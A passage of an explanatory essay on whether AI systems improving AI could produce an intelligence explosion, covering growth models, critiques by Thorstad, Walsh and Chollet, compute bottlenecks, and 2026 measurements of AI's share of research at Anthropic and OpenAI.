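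The no-new-ideas version holds up better against this evidence. Reinforcement learning and search are both decades old, and a defender can say that even the new proofs recombine known techniques. The zeta paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, but the mathematician Frank Calegari said no one had imagined proving its result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. A later OpenAI paper, mentioned by thezvi in *AI #197*, may have built new theory instead of just solving a known problem, but critics dispute this because they think it should have cited earlier work. Human mathematicians also make discoveries by combining known methods, so a standard that dismisses every such result would dismiss much of their work.

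### What models still lack

People learn from far fewer examples than it takes to train a model. The strongest evidence that a model can also learn efficiently comes from ARC-AGI version 3, where Astra learned new games with less trial and error than most people. But Astra had first been trained on a vast amount of text, and that training was as inefficient as ever. This matters more for some jobs than others. A model already trained on most of mathematics can start on a new theorem quickly, but it might still need a great many examples to learn a skill that people have hardly written about, such as running a particular factory.

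Models also don't learn permanently from their work. Developers can't easily let the weights keep changing, because the same weights store everything a network has learned, and training it on new material tends to damage what it learned earlier. Researchers have called this catastrophic forgetting since the late 1980s. This weakness underlies Bostrom's caution about recursive self-improvement.

The reply is that notes can substitute for much of the learning that would otherwise require changing a model's weights. Astra's scores support this, since better memory raised its result from 62.7 to 99.9 percent while its weights stayed fixed. Companies also retrain often. OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra within a few months, and each new version can learn from records of what the last one did. This may be enough for Good's loop, because the improvement can happen between generations.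 But a short game is only a limited test of memory. A researcher who spends two years on a problem acquires judgment that is hard to write down, and nobody has shown that notes can replace it.

Unreliability is the oldest of Marcus's complaints that still hold almost entirely. The research firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model that doesn't have the right answer gives a wrong one instead of admitting that it doesn't know. GPT-6.2 Astra did this 51 percent of the time, down from 92 percent for its predecessor, The Next Web reports. But it did worse than the earlier model at customer support for a bank and at reasoning over long documents. thezvi writes that Astra is intelligent but became less useful in many ways. An unreliable model can still be valuable in mathematics, because the proof checker Lean rejects faulty proofs and the model can try again. A model that is brilliant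 but sometimes wrong is much less useful for work that has no such checker.

Test scores can be unreliable. OpenAI altered five figures in its Astra announcement after publication, and its stated hallucination rate went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back to 4.2. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the word "benchmaxxing" for re-running tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI replied that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch for innocent reasons, and proposed that companies explain every revision. Flaws in the tests can also make models look worse than they are. The old ARC harness lowered Sol's scores, and Epoch had to correct FrontierMath after finding errors in 42 percent of its problems, since a wrong answer key can cause a correct solution to be marked as a failure.

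Yann LeCun objects that language models are the wrong kind of system. He argues that mistakes compound over the tokens of an answer, as they do over the steps of a long task. If each token has a probability e of being a fatal mistake, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n. With one mistake per thousand tokens, a 1,000-token answer is right 37 percent of the time and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts. This assumes that a model can't notice and fix its mistakes, but reasoning models routinely do. The zeta paper, which is 199 pages long and has a Lean proof, would have been almost impossible to produce if errors accumulated in this way.

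LeCun's other argument, that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world, has held up better. He calculates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data by sight as the largest language models get from all their text. His November 2026 complaint about driverless cars and robots rests on this point, and the recent successes don't address it. Astra worked out how unfamiliar game worlds behave, but those worlds were flat grids that changed only when the player moved.

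LeCun would replace language models, the current leading design, with systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next, including the results of their own actions. He would train them with backpropagation. If he is right, language models will stall at tasks that depend on the physical world, and deep learning will continue with a different design.

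## When AI that improves AI would produce an explosion

The exponential trends in effective compute and time horizons would lead to a singularity in Good's sense only through a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Economists have a standard formula for how research turns into progress. With one change, it gives the conditions under which such a loop would speed up or die out.

### The loop as a formula

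The quantity that grows in this model is software efficiency, A, the amount of useful work that AI software gets out of a given number of operations. It depends on research effort, S, which is roughly the number of researchers:

growth rate of A = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers improve software half as fast once it is twice as efficient. The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of one another's work.

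While people do the research, S grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose AI takes over all of it and the number of chips stays fixed. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so S doubles too. The extra researchers multiply the growth rate by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. Growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

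The ratio r is the returns to research, or how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If λ = 1 and r = 1.2, β is about 0.83. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.17, or about 1.12, so the next doubling takes about 0.89 times as long. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would take only about nine times as long as the first. If r is 0.7 instead, β is about 1.43 and each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the one before.

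The table shows how long software would take to improve by various factors if the first doubling took six months.

| r | 32 times | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.0 years | 3.1 years | 4.1 years | 4.6 years |
| 1.0 | 2.5 years | 5 years | 10 years | never |
| 0.7 | 4.9 years | 27 years | 550 years | never |

No real process could follow the top row to its end. By the 47th doubling, software would be 70 trillion times as efficient as at the start, and the next doubling would take less than a day. But any task takes some minimum number of operations, and training and testing a model take time. As software approached such limits, further gains would get harder than the formula assumes, and r would fall below 1. Growth in a real explosion would therefore follow an S-curve, and the explosion's importance would depend on how far software improved before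 growth slowed.

An r below 1 doesn't rule out a burst of progress either. If automation suddenly gave a company ten times as much research effort, then with λ = 1 and r = 0.7, a thousandfold improvement would take 2.7 years, compared with five years at a steady doubling every six months. Progress would then slow so much that a millionfold improvement would take 55 years, compared with ten at the steady rate.

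### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad first argues that the burden of proof is on those who predict such long-lasting explosive growth. He considers it very unlikely in advance, so a few suggestive arguments are not enough. A commenter on *Summary*, a forum post about his paper, replied that the world economy has grown roughly hyperbolically over the long run, and that expecting an old pattern to continue is not extraordinary. This reply is weakened by the fact that Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues also extrapolated a long hyperbolic pattern when they forecast population.

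His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold, and transistor counts kept doubling about every two years only because companies put in far more labour and money.

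These figures show that β is greater than zero, but not that r is less than 1. In the semiconductor case, an eighteen-fold rise in effort is about 4 doublings, and 43 years of Moore's law is about 21 doublings, so r is around 5. Ideas got harder to find much more slowly than chips improved. This doesn't mean that chip progress was close to an explosion, since a denser chip couldn't design its successor. But in Thorstad's example of diminishing returns, returns were high enough that a feedback loop would have accelerated if one had existed. The commenter on *Summary* makes the same general point that research output can grow faster than the difficulty of research.

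Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the rest doesn't change, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. The fourth is physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, denser circuits are harder to cool, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These limits would slow a loop that needed better hardware, but would have less effect on one that improved only software.

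His last reason concerns what A measures. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponentially more computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad invited defenders of the singularity to suggest a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially.

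METR's time horizon, published the following year, is a candidate measure, but the same progress looks linear on Epoch's index. The Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh had already pointed out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear if we measure intelligence on a logarithmic scale. The growth model partly avoids this problem because it counts research labour and needs no unit of intelligence. A huge increase in research labour would matter a great deal even if each machine were no cleverer than a good human researcher. But it would not be enough for the version of the hypothesis that Thorstad rejects, which requires machines far more intelligent than any person.

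Thorstad also examines an argument for fast growth from the philosopher David Chalmers, who proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, Chalmers compared Alan Turing, whose work led to the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Some of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

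Nick Bostrom modelled the growth rate of an AI's intelligence as the design effort going into it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. In the version behind his 18-month explosion, effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to it. This sets β at zero, so each equal percentage gain in intelligence takes no more effort than the last. Thorstad is right that the history of computing doesn't support this assumption. The estimates of r from real research, including his semiconductor example, all imply a β above zero.

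### What Walsh and Chollet add

In 2016 Walsh expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but he thought runaway growth was improbable. He considered one of his strongest arguments to be that skill at a task is different from the ability to improve one's own learning. For example, deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but those gains had not made deep learning itself any better.

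Walsh's example was fair at the time. By 2025, though, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent built on a language model, had found ways to shorten the training of language models by 1 percent. The gain is small, and people chose the problem, but an AI system did improve the training of the kind of model it is built on, which Walsh said was not happening. His distinction still matters, because a system could be excellent at making known algorithms faster and poor at thinking of new ones.

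Walsh also showed that endless self-improvement can have a ceiling. If a system starts at 100 and each gain is half the previous one, starting with 50, it goes to 150, 175, 187.5 and so on without ever passing 200. With an r of 0.7, by contrast, software improves ever more slowly but has no upper limit. Progress might also be limited because some problems have no general solution by any algorithm, and others take so many steps that even exponential growth in computing power would hardly help. Walsh conceded that AI mostly relies on approximate methods that work well enough in practice, and designing a better neural network doesn't require a perfect solution.

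François Chollet, the designer of ARC-AGI, argued against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay by comparing it with science. Science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, which lead to more discoveries. Yet he judged that it has advanced at a roughly constant pace, even though the number of scientists and the resources they use have grown exponentially. Chollet also held that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain, so improving the brain alone would achieve little.

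The comparison with science is a useful warning about diminishing returns, but discoveries give scientists better tools without producing more scientists. In Good's argument, more efficient AI software would directly increase the number of AIs doing research. The pace of science as a whole is also hard to measure, because there is no agreed way to compare the importance of discoveries.

### A weaker hypothesis

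The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, by then at the research organisation Forethought, replied to Thorstad and other critics in "Rebooting the Singularity". They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, which relies on the growth assumptions Thorstad attacks, from a weak version that needs less growth. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has better arguments behind it and avoids much of the criticism. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that self-improvement could credibly cause changes relevant to safety in a short time.

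Even on this reply, the burst of progress at r = 0.7 would probably satisfy the weak version, and it could be dangerous if companies and governments had only months to react. But it would not be an intelligence explosion as Good described it. A participant in the discussion of *Summary* compared short-lived acceleration to world population between 1800 and 2000, which grew much larger without a break in history. Another thought a few days of explosive growth would be enough for a singularity, since people would no longer be the most intelligent agents or control their own future. They disagree less about mathematics than about whether "singularity" refers to the growth itself or to the loss of control that might follow.

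Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defended the strong version with evidence about r, but a reader found mistakes in their draft. The draft gave r as 1.51 for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation, and cited a 2024 survey by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. The reader found a median of 1.08 in the survey, and noticed that the lower end of the range should have been 0.82, not 0.082. Kirk-Giannini agreed that both numbers needed correcting. He said he had meant to use a simpler estimate from the same table, 1.66, because he distrusted the more complicated statistical model behind the other estimate.

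All of these values for r are above 1, but they imply different speeds. With λ = 1, infinitely many doublings would take about 20 times as long as the first doubling if r were 1.08, and about four times as long if r were 1.66, even though both values come from the same history of the same field.

### Do copies count as extra researchers?

The model assumes that twice the effective compute provides twice as many AI researchers, each as useful as the last. The reader who found the mistakes also rejected this assumption. Human researchers bring different training and ideas to a problem, but copies of one AI are identical. Letting ChatGPT think for twice as long doesn't make its results twice as good either.

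Kirk-Giannini replied that automated researchers would work on many problems in parallel, so accuracy on a single task is the wrong comparison. He imagined copying a talented engineer called Ava, whose copies would start with the same knowledge but could learn different things later. A company that hired more people instead would have to take weaker and weaker candidates. The critic accepted that a few copies of Ava would increase output roughly in proportion, but argued that a large company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots, and that science depends on disagreement between different people.

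The formula can represent this dispute with an exponent, γ. If research effort grows in proportion to A^γ instead of A, the condition for acceleration becomes γ × r > 1. An r of 1.2 is enough when γ is 1, but when γ is 0.8 the product is 0.96 and growth slows. Estimates of r are so close to 1 that even a modest loss from copying could determine whether growth accelerates.

λ already covers duplicated work among human researchers, so it may include part of this loss. Copies might duplicate more work than humans do, for the reasons the critic gives, or less, since they can share notes instantly. Developers could also train models differently to make them more varied. Each new generation of AI might be both better at research and more numerous, which would push γ above 1. Thought experiments about Ava can't show which effect is larger.

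### An explosion in software alone

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether the loop could run with a fixed stock of chips. They start from an AI system that can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. They argue that soon after developing such a system, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. That alone would make progress much faster, but whether it kept accelerating would depend on r.

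To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. In image recognition, one of the fields they examine, the computing power needed to run a network at a given accuracy fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. If research effort takes longer than 15 months to double, r is above 1. Across several fields, they conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. They hold the number of chips fixed to simplify the analysis, and note that a growing supply would make an explosion more likely.

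In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a probability of about 60 percent that such an explosion would produce more than three years of AI progress in under a year, and about 20 percent that it would produce more than ten. One reader objected that half the inputs to an important estimate were guesses from five employees of AI companies, and worried that the formal presentation would make the result look better supported than it was. The forecast is best read as the judgment of people who have thought carefully about the problem.

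In a 2025 article, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued that the debate needs experiments and gave two of the main published estimates of r. Tadepalli (2026) collects most of the main estimates and adds a new one in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

| Field | Researchers | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
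| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Mainly language models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only one range excludes values below 1. The estimates also share some of their evidence. For instance, both of Davidson's papers draw heavily on the 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues.

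The uncertainty comes from the disagreement over how fast algorithms improve. Tadepalli, an economist at the research centre GovAI, divides the logarithm of yearly growth in efficiency (about 2.5x) by the logarithm of yearly growth in research staff (about 2.4x), which gives 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. The same calculation gives 1.3 with the standard efficiency estimate of 3x a year, 2.7 with Anson Ho's best guess of 10x, and 0.5 with the 1.57x that Patel and Han measured in small models.

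Two features of the historical record probably make r look higher than it would be in a software-only explosion. First, some of the measured efficiency gain came from using transformers on ever larger computers, and that gain would end if the stock of chips were fixed. If Tadepalli had counted only the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale, r would have been about 0.1. Second, researchers had more chips for experiments every year, but the calculation attributes all the progress to the growing number of researchers. Ho and Whitfill find suggestive evidence that returns exceed 1, but warn that it rests on weak data and misspecified models.

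### Efficiency and capability

The simple model treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough beginners could replace any expert. Tadepalli illustrates the problem with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Under the model, some number of first-year computer science students would together do better research than Radford.

Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An explosion needs fast progress in both. If only efficiency improves, AI does its share of the work with fewer resources, but people still slow down the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of AI labour has to cover more tasks.

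Thorstad's tenfold limit from bottlenecks assumes that research output can't grow faster than its slowest part. Tadepalli instead allows extra work on some tasks to make up partly for too little on others. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how far it can, automating nine-tenths of research could multiply output by up to about 370, given unlimited AI labour.

Tadepalli measures capability by combining METR's time horizons with the distribution of task lengths in METR's test. By this measure, each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60 percent of the work that still needs people, so four doublings would leave less than 3 percent of it. The capability ratio that corresponds to r is 3.45, with a range of 0.6 to 8.2, so efficiency looks like the tighter constraint. That conclusion depends on METR's tasks being typical of AI research. If AI is slower to master choosing experiments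 and judging results, capability could be the tighter constraint.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and both conditions held in 49 percent of them. Tadepalli stresses that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges describe the spread of weak evidence. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

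### If experiments need scarce chips

None of this takes into account the computing power that experiments use. AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, and a company with a million automated researchers might still have only enough chips to run a few large tests at a time.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model this with a formula in which research effort F depends on research compute K and on labour L, whether human or artificial:

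F = (w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The weight w sets how much compute matters. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily more labour can make up for a lack of compute. At σ = 0 extra labour can't make up for it at all, and above 1 it substitutes well enough that compute never caps research. The table gives research effort, relative to its starting level, when labour grows, chips stay fixed and w is one half.

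| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Ideas must get easier to find |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | r above 2 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | r above 1 |

At σ = 0.5, even infinitely many researchers would only double the company's research effort. Growth could then accelerate only if β were negative, so that each discovery made the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β implausible, because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion without automation.

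The middle row depends on the weight given to thinking in research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7 for research generally, because about 70 percent of research spending goes to labour. With that weight, r would have to exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Among the central estimates, only Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models exceeds that. AI companies probably spend a larger share of their research budgets on equipment, which would raise the threshold further.

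To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years. If companies responded by using far more of it per employee, that suggests computing power and researchers can replace each other. This approach gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ, which makes an explosion possible if r is above 1.

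The other approach counts experiments instead of raw compute. As leading models grew, the cost of testing an idea at nearly full size rose faster than wages. On this view, companies kept paying for the increasingly expensive experiments because extra staff couldn't replace them. This gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

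The data are too poor to choose between these results. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments a company can run, which the second approach is supposed to measure. The first result is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ fell to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, though the margin of error includes 1.

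The disagreement is mainly about how large an experiment has to be. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more of them. This helps if small experiments are informative enough. If researchers have to test each idea at close to the size of the leading model, better algorithms don't allow more experiments, because they also make the leading model's use of the same chips more effective, and each experiment has to match that model. Small tests understated the transformer's advantage, which is a reason to worry that they aren't informative enough. But AI systems doing research might become better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, or at choosing which experiments to run.

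Training time is a separate obstacle. Each new model can take months to train, and at r = 1.2 with a first doubling of six months, the eleventh doubling would have to take less than two months. Eth and Davidson suggest that more efficient algorithms could also shorten training runs. But a company that uses an efficiency gain to finish training sooner can't use the same gain to train a more capable model.

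Later work hasn't resolved the question. Tadepalli, writing 14 months after Whitfill and Wu, calls compute for experiments one of the biggest potential bottlenecks but leaves it out of the model. The 49 percent figure therefore applies only to a world where compute for experiments is never scarce.

### The parameters that remain unmeasured

Researchers have rough estimates of how quickly software improves, though the estimates differ by about a factor of ten. For several other parts of the model, researchers have little more than assumptions.

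| Parameter | What it determines | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| λ | How much parallel researchers duplicate one another's work | Mostly guesses |
| γ | How much research each doubling of AI copies adds | Thought experiments |
| σ | Whether labour can replace compute for experiments | One dataset, with results of 2.58 and about 0 |
| β at much higher efficiency | How soon easy improvements run out | None beyond past trends |
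| Limits of software | How far an explosion could go | Speculative estimates |

Researchers can't estimate most of these numbers from historical data, because companies hired more people and bought more chips at the same time. Experiments could separate the two effects. A company could give similar research teams different amounts of compute and compare what they discover, or give one team many copies of an AI researcher and another only a few. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ, and also intend to estimate λ and how quickly ideas get harder to find. A commenter on Ho and Whitfill's article would rather study the research tasks themselves and find out whether deep learning is overcoming the obstacles to automating them, such as its need for large amounts of data and its inability to keep learning on the job.

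## How much AI now speeds up research and the economy

No company has published experiments of this kind, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to report how much of their own research AI does. Most of their figures measure how much work people delegate to AI. Whether Good's loop has started depends on how much faster models improve as a result, which is harder to measure.

### What the companies count

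Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

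The percentage depends on what counts as code. Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, and some articles later reported that the prediction had come true at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argued that it had not. Anthropic has since said that its leaders' estimates of 90 percent or more include scripts and experimental code, whereas the 80 percent covers only code that went into production.

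In September Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI. At the lowest level, AL0, people do everything themselves. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work had reached at least AL3, and none had reached AL5.

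This is a very fast change in how people work, but it doesn't mean research is speeding up at the same rate. A task moves up a level when a researcher can describe it in one sentence instead of ten, even if it takes almost as long to finish. The ratings are also uncertain. Anthropic based them on internal records such as Slack messages, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

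In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays, of eight running hours each, for every day they worked themselves. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000.

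eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that those 3.1 workdays measure how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that makes a discovery. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the cases where agents succeeded at tasks that take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

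### Why more code need not mean faster progress

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law, applies inside the laboratories too. Suppose that writing code takes half of a research project and AI makes it eight times faster. Coding then takes a sixteenth of the project's original time, the rest still takes half, and the project runs only 1.8 times as fast. The table gives the overall speedup for other cases.

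| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That part 4x faster | That part 8x faster | That part instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2x | 1.3x | 1.3x |
| 50% | 1.6x | 1.8x | 2x |
| 75% | 2.3x | 2.9x | 4x |
| 90% | 3.1x | 4.7x | 10x |

Anthropic has already run into this limit. Its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, and staff have more project ideas than the company can pursue. The company says that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures quantity, not quality. Some of the code is for jobs that nobody would have done otherwise. In April, for instance, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but without Claude probably nobody would have done it.

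The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found a similar gap outside the AI companies. In results published in September 2026, AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent. If Amdahl's law fully explained the gap, coding would have been a little over a third of the work of releasing software. Other explanations are possible, such as developers writing longer programs than they need.

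Research also needs chips for experiments, and they are scarce at OpenAI. For security reasons, the company restricted where staff could run its Astra model in August, and in the following week the chips allocated to training models of that class fell by 59 percent. Experiments on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity within the same week, so researchers evidently had plenty of other work waiting for chips. When experiments are already waiting, an agent that writes them faster may only lengthen the queue. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but the company also had far more computing power than in 2025, so it can't say how much of the increase came from agents.

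Anthropic replies that most progress in AI is incremental. Researchers make something bigger, find out what breaks, fix it and try again, and Anthropic says AI is already good at this. It says ideas as important as the transformer come years apart. On this view, automating everything except the choice of direction would still speed up progress a great deal, because each researcher could direct far more work. The measurements of algorithmic progress up to 2023 support Anthropic's claim that large ideas are rare. But they also show that most of the gain came from one of those ideas, used with more and more chips.

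### How well agents do research

AI is strongest when people have fixed the goal and a program can measure success. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 sped up the code about 3x on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so Anthropic warns against reading 52x as a speedup of real training.

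In a second experiment, Anthropic gave Claude agents more freedom and asked them how a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

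Choosing a research direction is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in its researchers' work when the researcher had chosen badly, showed Claude only what had happened up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 percent of the time, against 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. These rates don't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when they chose badly. At 127 moments when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. The improvement from 51 to 64 percent is more informative than either figure alone, since both models faced the same moments.

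In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two AI research projects that had not yet been published, so the model could not have seen the work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers judged the results and rejected both. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, but the results match Anthropic's own description of its models as good at carrying out experiments and much weaker at deciding what is worth finding out.

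### How much faster people work

The most reliable way to measure a speedup is a randomised trial. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks on open-source software they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to save them 24 percent of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20 percent.

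That slowdown finding is out of date. In a second METR trial later in 2025, developers from the first trial finished about 18 percent faster with AI, though the margin of error included no effect. By then many developers were unwilling to give up AI, and some held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore missed some of the work where AI helps most, and METR decided to change the design.

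People in the first trial judged their own speed badly, yet most newer figures come from asking people how much AI helps them. In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, people reported gains of 1.4x to 2x. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. An earlier Anthropic risk report relied on a survey of only 16 employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised this because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. METR also said the report overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do all of it.

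### Has the pace of progress doubled?

Faster individual researchers matter for Good's loop only if models improve faster too. In May 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. In its August risk report, summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic similarly said that AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. In the safety report it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic also found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI.

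METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November, may seem to contradict this. Besides the 1.9x from Anthropic's benchmark index, METR estimated that overall model development was about twice as fast as in March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3x to 3x. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR ruled out growth in computing power as the explanation and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

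The two findings are compatible. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast as before, which is less than a doubling. METR's estimate also came later and included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The difference between 1.8x and 2x means little when the range is 1.3x to 3x.

METR found that Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant. Fully autonomous contributions didn't yet matter much, though METR saw signs that they soon might. Staff were more enthusiastic, and in informal Slack polls in October some estimated that AI made them as much as 12 times faster. If they really worked that fast and progress only doubled, bottlenecks must have limited most of the gain. They may also have overestimated their speedup, as METR's developers did.

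Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal" (quoted by Globaia). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

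Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome evidence of rapid progress. METR's independence makes the estimate more credible than Anthropic's own figures would be, but it covers only one company over one year. Naam's figures for real research tasks at OpenAI suggest slower change.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

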